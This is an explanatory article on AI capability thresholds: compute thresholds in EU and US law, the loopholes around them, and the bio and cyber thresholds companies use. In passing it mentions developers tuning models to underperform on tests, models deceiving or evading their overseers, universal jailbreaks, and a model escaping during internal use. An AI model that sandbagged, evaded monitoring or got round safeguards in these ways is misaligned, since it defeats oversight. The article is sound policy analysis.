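# Capability thresholds in AI safety: when a model is powerful enough to need stricter precautions

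## The question InstructGPT raised and the terms needed to answer it

A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must take stricter precautions with it. The precautions range from limits on who may use the model to a halt in its training. Developers have reason to set a threshold because training gives a large model abilities that nobody individually designed, and some of them could do harm. For example, skill at finding faults in software helps both the programmers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. Precautions also require money and time and hinder research, so few people want the strictest ones for every model. People disagree about which models need them and how a developer could know.

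A short argument from August 2022 contains much of that dispute. OpenAI had just published *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), its plan for making AI systems do what people intend. A forum user, dkirmani (2022), copied the text to LessWrong, a website where people discuss the risks of AI, in a post titled *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*. OpenAI had cited its InstructGPT models as evidence of progress. A commenter called Signer asked for the technical reason why training InstructGPT had been safe, and wanted one that ended in "therefore the probability of disaster is < 1e-9" (less than one in a billion). Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, asked who had claimed that it was safe. Signer conceded the popular intuition that a model of this kind would kill nobody, but objected to the habit of relying on informal intuitions about safety when running ever more capable systems.

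Nanda doubted that any substantial part of the existential risk from AI comes from a careful researcher deciding that a system at the level of GPT-3, the model underlying InstructGPT, is not frightening enough to isolate from the world. He thought that risk aversion strong enough to block promising research would sacrifice a lot, and that the benefit of removing risks of around one in a billion was negligible by comparison. He did not apply this argument to more powerful systems, with which he thought developers should try to be very conservative. Signer wanted explicit numbers for the trade-off. He also questioned the exemption for less powerful systems, but nobody in the thread answered when he asked, "Before running InstructGPT what was the technical reason why it wouldn't be powerful?"

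Nanda's position still requires someone to judge which systems are weak enough to skip the strict precautions. For precautions on training, that judgment has to come before the run, when there is no finished model to test. Calling InstructGPT a "GPT-3 level system" already makes that judgment. Nanda turned out to be right about the level, but developers can't use the outcome of a training run to justify starting it.

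### What InstructGPT was

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, a language model that had learnt to predict the next fragment of text on web pages. OpenAI announced the results on 27 January 2022, and Kahn (2022) reported them in *Fortune* the same day, in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. The paper followed in March. The team used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

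About 40 contractors supplied the human feedback. First, they wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Third, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors. In the plan that dkirmani reposted, OpenAI said fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training, plus some 20,000 hours of human feedback.

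The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very few examples of either. GPT-3 could also do these tasks, but it needed more careful prompting. The InstructGPT models still made simple mistakes, such as inventing facts and missing false premises in questions.

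Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the models served their users, not how dangerous they were, and a model can please its users without being able to hurt anyone. The results do show why the word "powerful" in Signer's question needs a definition, because it could refer to computation or to usefulness to an ordinary user. InstructGPT took only a little more computation than GPT-3, but that addition made a small model more useful than one over a hundred times its size.

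### What a threshold does

A threshold turns a word like "powerful" into a rule by making a precaution compulsory once a measurable feature reaches a set level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that this level should be fixed before development starts, because some safeguards take a long time to build and because safety decisions otherwise become ad hoc.

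When the feature is an ability, the rule is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then precautions Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. The "if" is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined attempt to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the parameters that make up the model. A developer who cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

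Much of the appeal of this form is political. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same commitment, since the sceptic expects it to require little more than some testing. The "if" condition is hard to test. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have novices build and release a real weapon with the model's help, so developers use easier substitutes, and the Carnegie Endowment paper recommends starting the precautions when tests suggest that the ability is near, before it is plainly there.

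A threshold can also be based on features other than abilities, such as compute. A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used to train a model, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A developer can work out the figure from the plans for the training run. But compute is only loosely linked to danger. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that better algorithms may produce a high-risk system with less compute than expected, and that a compute threshold also covers large models that are harmless. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

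Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm. The Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers have adopted capability thresholds more than any other kind, partly because testing an ability is easier than estimating a risk. But testing usually requires an existing model, and it can miss the conditions in which the model is used after release, which also affect how much damage an ability does.

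A risk threshold limits harm directly by setting a maximum for its probability and severity. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, and the Frontier Model Forum judged that reliable risk estimates were not yet possible.

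These distinctions explain why Signer and Nanda never quite reached agreement in the LessWrong exchange. Signer's one in a billion is a risk threshold. Nanda replied with a capability threshold, "GPT-3 level", but gave no test for it. In the last question, Signer accepted the switch to capability and asked for the missing test or some other basis for predicting the result.

A note in OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that these terms have no universally accepted definition. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) adds deployment context and level of autonomy to the features a threshold could be based on. It also says that any threshold should be verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments, and should allow for uncertainty. The survey warns of a conflict of interest, because a company that estimates its own risk may set the estimate too low, deliberately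 or not, and so stay below the threshold.

### Training, internal use and release

The precaution needs to be defined as carefully as the feature, because a model can do harm at different stages of its development and use. In its first scaling policy, Anthropic (2023), a competitor of OpenAI, separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one. A thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model, or a model could escape on its own while staff were using it internally. Anthropic therefore separated "containment measures", which it must meet to train a model or continue training it, from "deployment measures", which cover use by its own employees as well as by customers.

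OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divides the stages differently. OpenAI graded each model from "low" to "critical", before and after adding safeguards, in four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model that reached "high" before safeguards required tighter security around its weights. With safeguards in place, OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower, and would develop further only those that scored "high" or lower. A footnote describes deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", which, read literally, leaves use by OpenAI's own staff outside the rule on release.

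The stages matter for InstructGPT because training already involved contact with the world. Nanda noted in passing that letting GPT-3 talk to contractors who give feedback is one way of letting it out of its box. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to address any danger in that contact, but a rule for training would have had to rely on a forecast or on tests of GPT-3 before fine-tuning began.

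### How the idea became company policy

None of these companies had such a rule when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and self-proliferation, and separately for any propensity to use them harmfully. They argued that bad results should delay or pause training as well as release. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic credited the original suggestion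 to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme and cautioned that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately. OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the companies remained free to define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. Governments made a looser promise at the same summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop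 shared risk thresholds. The companies have kept changing their policies since, and Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its own in February 2026.

### Six places to put the line

People who agree that there should be thresholds disagree about what they should measure. Some favour training compute, which a developer can know before the run begins. Others would wait for evidence that a model can carry out a specific dangerous task, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. A broader criterion is general autonomy, meaning how long and varied a piece of work the model can finish without human help. Researchers who worry about the model's own conduct look for the ability to act against its overseers by deceiving them, evading their monitoring or sabotaging their work. Others would base the threshold on expected harm, whatever ability causes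 it. Under the most demanding view, developers may not train a model until they have shown that doing so is safe. Shiroe, another commenter in the LessWrong thread, described an extreme form of this view, in which developers must prove mathematically that a system will be aligned before they start to build it. Shiroe thought this would be a great approach for a civilisation that could coordinate well and had unlimited time.

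## The view that training compute should mark the line

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, supported compute thresholds partly because a developer can calculate the figure in advance. They linked compute to risk indirectly, reasoning that more compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text) and that a lower loss tends to bring more abilities. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. People also rely on such a model more, so its mistakes matter more.

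Researchers have measured a regular relationship between compute and loss across many models, called a scaling law. The links from loss to abilities and from abilities to harm are weaker. Abilities sometimes seem to jump while the loss falls smoothly, and the harm an ability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

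Heim and Koessler still preferred training compute as a starting point for regulation, because the better proxies come too late or are too easy to manipulate. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a known test while leaving the underlying ability intact. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold helps less, since a smaller run with the same design and training method generally produces a weaker model. Compute is also hard to hide, because a company that rents out chips can count the hours they run without seeing the model's design or training data. Finally, larger runs cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

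### Counting the compute in a training run

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute, in FLOP, is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

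Meta has published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. An outsider can check the result from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, the Llama run would have taken 10,000 A100s about 20 weeks, or longer in practice, because chips rarely reach full speed. Meta used newer, faster chips, but a run this size still needs thousands of them for weeks.

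It is harder to agree on what to count. The formula covers the main training run, or pre-training, but developers work on a model further afterwards. Heim and Koessler would leave out that later work because fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Other companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting each version would be a burden. In contrast, a recital of the European Union (EU) AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total.

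### The thresholds in law

Legislators have set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the EU and 10^26 in the United States. The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two states have since used the same figure.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" (wording of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

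A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The notification must include an estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The developer may add arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". These arguments must concern what the model can do, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model keeps its classification. A developer that gives notice before training can offer only forecasts, so the presumption is hardest to rebut when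 compute is most useful.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. The developer may ask for a review after six months if it has new reasons.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models are general-purpose. They apply it to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The guidelines exempt a model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

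California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use.

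New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither of the two states nor the EU forbids training or releasing a model merely because it has crossed the threshold, but proposals for a worldwide cap on compute would.

### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

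As the Frontier Model Forum warned, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours using compute to regulate AI, concedes that progress in hardware and software will weaken many compute-based measures. Estimates for language models suggest that the compute needed falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 3.3 × 10^24 in one year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. A fixed threshold will therefore exempt increasingly capable models from stricter precautions.

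Hooker (2024), a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because smaller models were becoming more capable. She reported that the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years, and that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

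The Falcon example is weaker than it looks, because the laws' thresholds are based on compute, not parameters. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon is 22 times larger but took only five times as much compute to train. That is still a large reduction, since Meta's model came out only seven months after Falcon.

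Developers can also shift compute from training to use. A model may write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best, and neither adds to its training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on each answer can usually cut the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per answer can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They warned that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure this tradeoff. The expense would deter most users, though perhaps not a well-funded attacker who needs only a few good answers.

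This conflicts with the view of Heim and Koessler, who accepted that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute but thought it unlikely that they would let a model skip several generations. A 100-fold difference in training compute roughly separates a model well below the EU's threshold from one well above it. If Pistillo and Villalobos are even roughly right, training compute has become a poor guide to what a determined user can get from a model.

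Distillation is another way to save compute. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, or uses an existing one, and then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's outputs. The student may be nearly as capable as its teacher and still fall below 10^25 FLOP, as the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, although the EU could classify it on other grounds. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated the saving at up to about tenfold and wanted regulators to allow for it when they count a student's compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives companies a further reason to use less compute, beyond the commercial ones, because doing so lets them escape scrutiny.

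Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to which of the largest models are most capable. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, defended the thresholds by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a likely exception. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch thought OpenAI had put more of its effort into the training that follows pre-training, on a smaller model. Heim and Koessler proposed leaving this later training out of the compute count.

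Tools trained for a single biological task generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of their data. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could therefore be a serious risk far below any general threshold. The 2023 executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker found that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it sixfold without appearing clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. California did not adopt a separate biological threshold, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models may not cover a tool that only designs proteins.

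Hooker's more basic complaint was that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number. Heim and Koessler offered a rationale after the fact. The most advanced models in 2024 were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold covered existing frontier models, while the American one would cover only their successors. This explains which models each government would examine, but it does not identify an amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

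### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because they don't conclude that a model is dangerous just because it crosses one. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, then use closer tests to decide which precautions are necessary. Because compute is a crude measure, crossing the threshold should trigger light duties such as notification and testing. A few precautions, such as protecting the weights, can start during training, as long as the developer may relax them if the model proves harmless. They compare this approach to EU law on online platforms, which requires services with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks without first showing that any of them does harm. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, likewise say that compute should set "a floor,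 not a ceiling", and give more weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has paid for some tests and paperwork, which is tolerable for a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on chips. This also answers Hooker's objection that two models with the same compute face the same rule even when only one has had safety training, because tests can distinguish between them.

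Using compute as a filter to select models for testing does not answer the complaint about missed models, since a model that the filter passes over may never be tested. How much this matters depends on where dangerous abilities appear first. If they appear first in the largest runs, regulators will see them there and have some warning before smaller models catch up. GPT-5 does not contradict this expectation, because its training compute, like that of GPT-4.5, very probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's filter would have selected both. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is more likely to miss a capable model, because a developer that relies on a smaller model and more post-training might stay under it with a better product than a rival that went over.

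The larger gap in a compute threshold is models that follow a year or two behind the frontier. If a dangerous ability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the training compute needed to reproduce it falls threefold each year, another developer could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP a little over two years later, or sooner with distillation or more computation when the model is used. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for instance because of their reach or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The Commission can designate such a model, but only if it is aware of it. California defines a frontier model by the number of operations alone, so it has no comparable way to include these models.

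Lowering the thresholds as methods improve would close part of the gap, but more models would then need examination. Around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26. Even if both thresholds stay the same, the median projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold, because the same ability takes less compute, and also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can reach it. They wanted regulators to consider an update at least every couple of months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's figure when necessary, but in July 2026 it was still 10^25.

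One alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically as models improve. Hooker proposed scrutinising the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures including compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) leaves compute out of its definition of the frontier, which covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Both approaches would identify an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But they need performance results, which exist only after training. They also judge a model relative to its competitors, so if dangerous abilities became common, a model could fall behind the leaders and no longer be scrutinised, even though it was no safer than before.

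"Effective compute" would correct the compute count by expressing a model's performance as the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach it. Companies can use it internally, but Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it because researchers do not agree on which measure of performance to use and because calculating it requires a trained model.

In 2026, a large amount of training compute is still a good reason to test a model, but a small amount no longer justifies skipping the tests. The argument for using compute as a first filter is therefore strongest where regulators have another way to bring a model under the rules, as they do in the EU. Before a training run starts, compute is still the easiest of the proposed measures to estimate, and a developer can use the estimate to decide how well to guard the weights from the first day. To conclude that a planned model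 will be too weak to be dangerous, the developer would also need to know how efficient its methods are and how much compute users will add after training.

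## The view that specific dangerous tasks should mark the line

Supporters of task-based thresholds start with the harm they fear and work out what a malicious person would have to do to cause it. They treat a model as dangerous once it can do the part that this person cannot. Because the line depends on ability rather than compute, it can include a small, efficient model and exclude a large but harmless one. The developer can also match precautions to the danger. If the danger is biological, the company can filter questions about biology and leave most other uses alone.

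### From a threat model to a threshold

A developer derives a threshold of this kind from a threat model, which describes who could cause harm, by which steps, and what now prevents them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its 2023 policy, applies this method only to dangers that meet five criteria. A plausible route must lead from the model's ability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

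A biological example shows the steps. The developer first chooses an actor, such as a small group with science degrees but no experience of dangerous pathogens. Then it looks for what stops them. OpenAI's tests divide making a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release. Published information might get the group through some stages, but others depend on practical skills, such as working out why a laboratory process has failed, that people usually learn from experienced colleagues. The developer next asks whether the model could provide the help those colleagues would give. If it could, the developer finally judges how many people the group could then harm.

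The obstacle deserves more attention than the model's general helpfulness, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the group has an 80% chance of completing each of four stages and a 1% chance of completing the fifth, and that success at one stage does not affect the others. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8^4 × 0.01, or about 0.4%. Model A helps only with the four easy stages, making success at each certain, which raises the total to 1%. Model B helps only with the hard stage, raising the chance of success there to 50%, which raises the total to about 20%. A test that averaged the chance of success across stages would give 80% with Model A and 74% with Model B, and so would rank the safer model as more dangerous.

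The choice of actor also affects the precautions. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it said its main biological and chemical scenario involved many people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any subject) than by stealing the weights. Anthropic therefore did not require its security at that level to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. A threat model built around a foreign intelligence service would have led to a different decision.

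A fixed baseline also matters. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model appearing to add much. OpenAI avoids this by comparing a model with the tools of 2021. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic compares a model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

The method derives thresholds from scenarios, so it cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's second criterion also excludes dangers that the company cannot yet measure, however severe they might be. OpenAI puts some of these dangers into "research categories", which it studies but does not test for in every new model, so difficulty in measuring a danger can delay precautions against it.

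### The wording at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI has two levels in each category. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and "Critical" means it creates a new kind without ready precedent. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the wording below comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The table leaves out all three companies' thresholds for automated AI research.

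| Misuse | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | The model can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale |
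| Novel biological or chemical weapons | The model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team can develop and use a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can make a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: the model removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale. Critical: two alternative conditions, discussed below | The model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

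The companies agree most closely about novices and known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes the people a model might help in much more detail than OpenAI, which says only "an expert". Anthropic's footnotes give the example of a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. To meet the threshold, the model must let this team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, all the way from designing the agent to dispersing it. OpenAI's alternative condition also covers threats that are not novel. A system that made a known, regulated pathogen without human help would be Critical at OpenAI, but Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would not cover it.

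The largest difference concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and the policy has no threshold for the misuse of a model to break into computer systems. A model skilled at hacking can therefore require OpenAI's strictest precautions without crossing any misuse threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic may still take precautions against hacking under its other policies, but its scaling policy doesn't tie them to a stated level of skill.

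A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out an entire attack on "hardened targets" using "novel strategies", given only a high-level goal by a person.

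### The words that decide a verdict

Much depends on a few ordinary words, most often "significantly", which none of the three companies quantifies. In the example above, Model A raised the group's chance of success from 0.4% to 1%. That is two and a half times the original chance, which sounds significant, but an increase of only 0.6 percentage points, which may not. The word has no settled meaning until someone estimates the number of attackers. The increase seems small if only one group is trying, but it could produce several more attacks if thousands of people have the model and the intention.

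The phrase "basic technical backgrounds" raises a similar problem. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which covers both a microbiologist and a software engineer. OpenAI's novice has a basic "relevant" technical background, which probably excludes the engineer. A model that supplies a microbiology graduate with one missing skill is much weaker than a model that can guide a software engineer through the whole process. A company testing the weaker model could find plenty of dangerous uplift if it recruited biologists for its trials, but none if it recruited only engineers.

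Whether a model reaches OpenAI's High cyber level depends on how one reads "automating". Under the definition, one way a model can remove a bottleneck is by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model that cut an expert's work on each attack from a hundred hours to one would remove most of the bottleneck, but it would not automate the attack, because the expert would still have to do the last hour. When the definition was new, Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) of being "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber".

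Reasonable people could disagree about whether Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. In a separate test, Astra also discovered and used two zero-day flaws.

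One reader could say that this plainly meets the first condition. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended programs in common use, and huge numbers of important machines run them. A model that can defeat both can probably defeat many others, and waiting for a demonstration on each would be reckless. A stricter reader could answer that two products are not "many" critical systems, and that OpenAI's account doesn't make clear how much the experts did. For this reader, the second condition also remains unproven, because breaking into one machine doesn't show that a model can plan and carry out a whole attack on an organisation. On this reading, Astra belongs at High.

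OpenAI chose the first verdict. Its plain-language explanation changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", and "critical systems" to "well-protected systems". Both new phrases are easier to satisfy, which made the company more cautious in this case, but a developer with the same freedom could choose a narrow reading when precautions were inconvenient.

The burden of proof can matter more than the exact wording of a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, and it tightened its controls before deciding whether the model had reached that level. A developer that takes precautions when in doubt can work with a vague definition. If it waits for proof that a model meets the definition, vague wording gives it a reason to carry on as before.

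### How the definitions have changed

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its 2023 framework, saying they had played no operational part in its work. This was reasonable if the lower levels never triggered anything, but it also removed two public markers that outsiders could have used to track a model's progress toward the "high" level.

OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and mostly needed society-wide solutions, and that it would handle them through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He recalled that the 2023 framework's Critical level described content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief, and doubted that society could cope with such a model even with warning. He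 also reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had called the argument unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. His argument against excluding the highest level is strong, because a model that could persuade almost anyone of anything could surely cause harm on the scale OpenAI's framework covers, even if today's political advertising does not. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, partly because the expertise is classified and the materials are hard to get.

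Anthropic has redrawn its biological thresholds more than once. In March 2025 it added one for models that could "substantially uplift" the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by moderately resourced state programmes. A comprehensive rewrite followed in February 2026, and in May Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The July version covers only chemical and biological weapons, and it concerns a well-funded team instead of a state. Such a team is weaker than a state, but the model must do more to cross the threshold, because it has to replace a world-leading specialist rather than help a programme's existing staff. Anthropic's list of changes does not give an example of a model that would have crossed one version and not the other, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the threshold rose or fell.

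In February 2025, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold referred to a reduction of at least tenfold in the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack. The September version replaced that number with a more general phrase about additional expected harm on a severe scale. The new wording is closer to what matters, because a tenfold saving on an attack that does little damage is not a catastrophe. It is also harder to check, because someone has to estimate the harm.

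Companies will have to revise their thresholds while people are still learning how models might be misused, but revisions also let a company move a threshold as its own models approach it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of changes, which show that a threshold has moved. These lists would be more useful if the companies also applied the old and new definitions to the same model and published both results.

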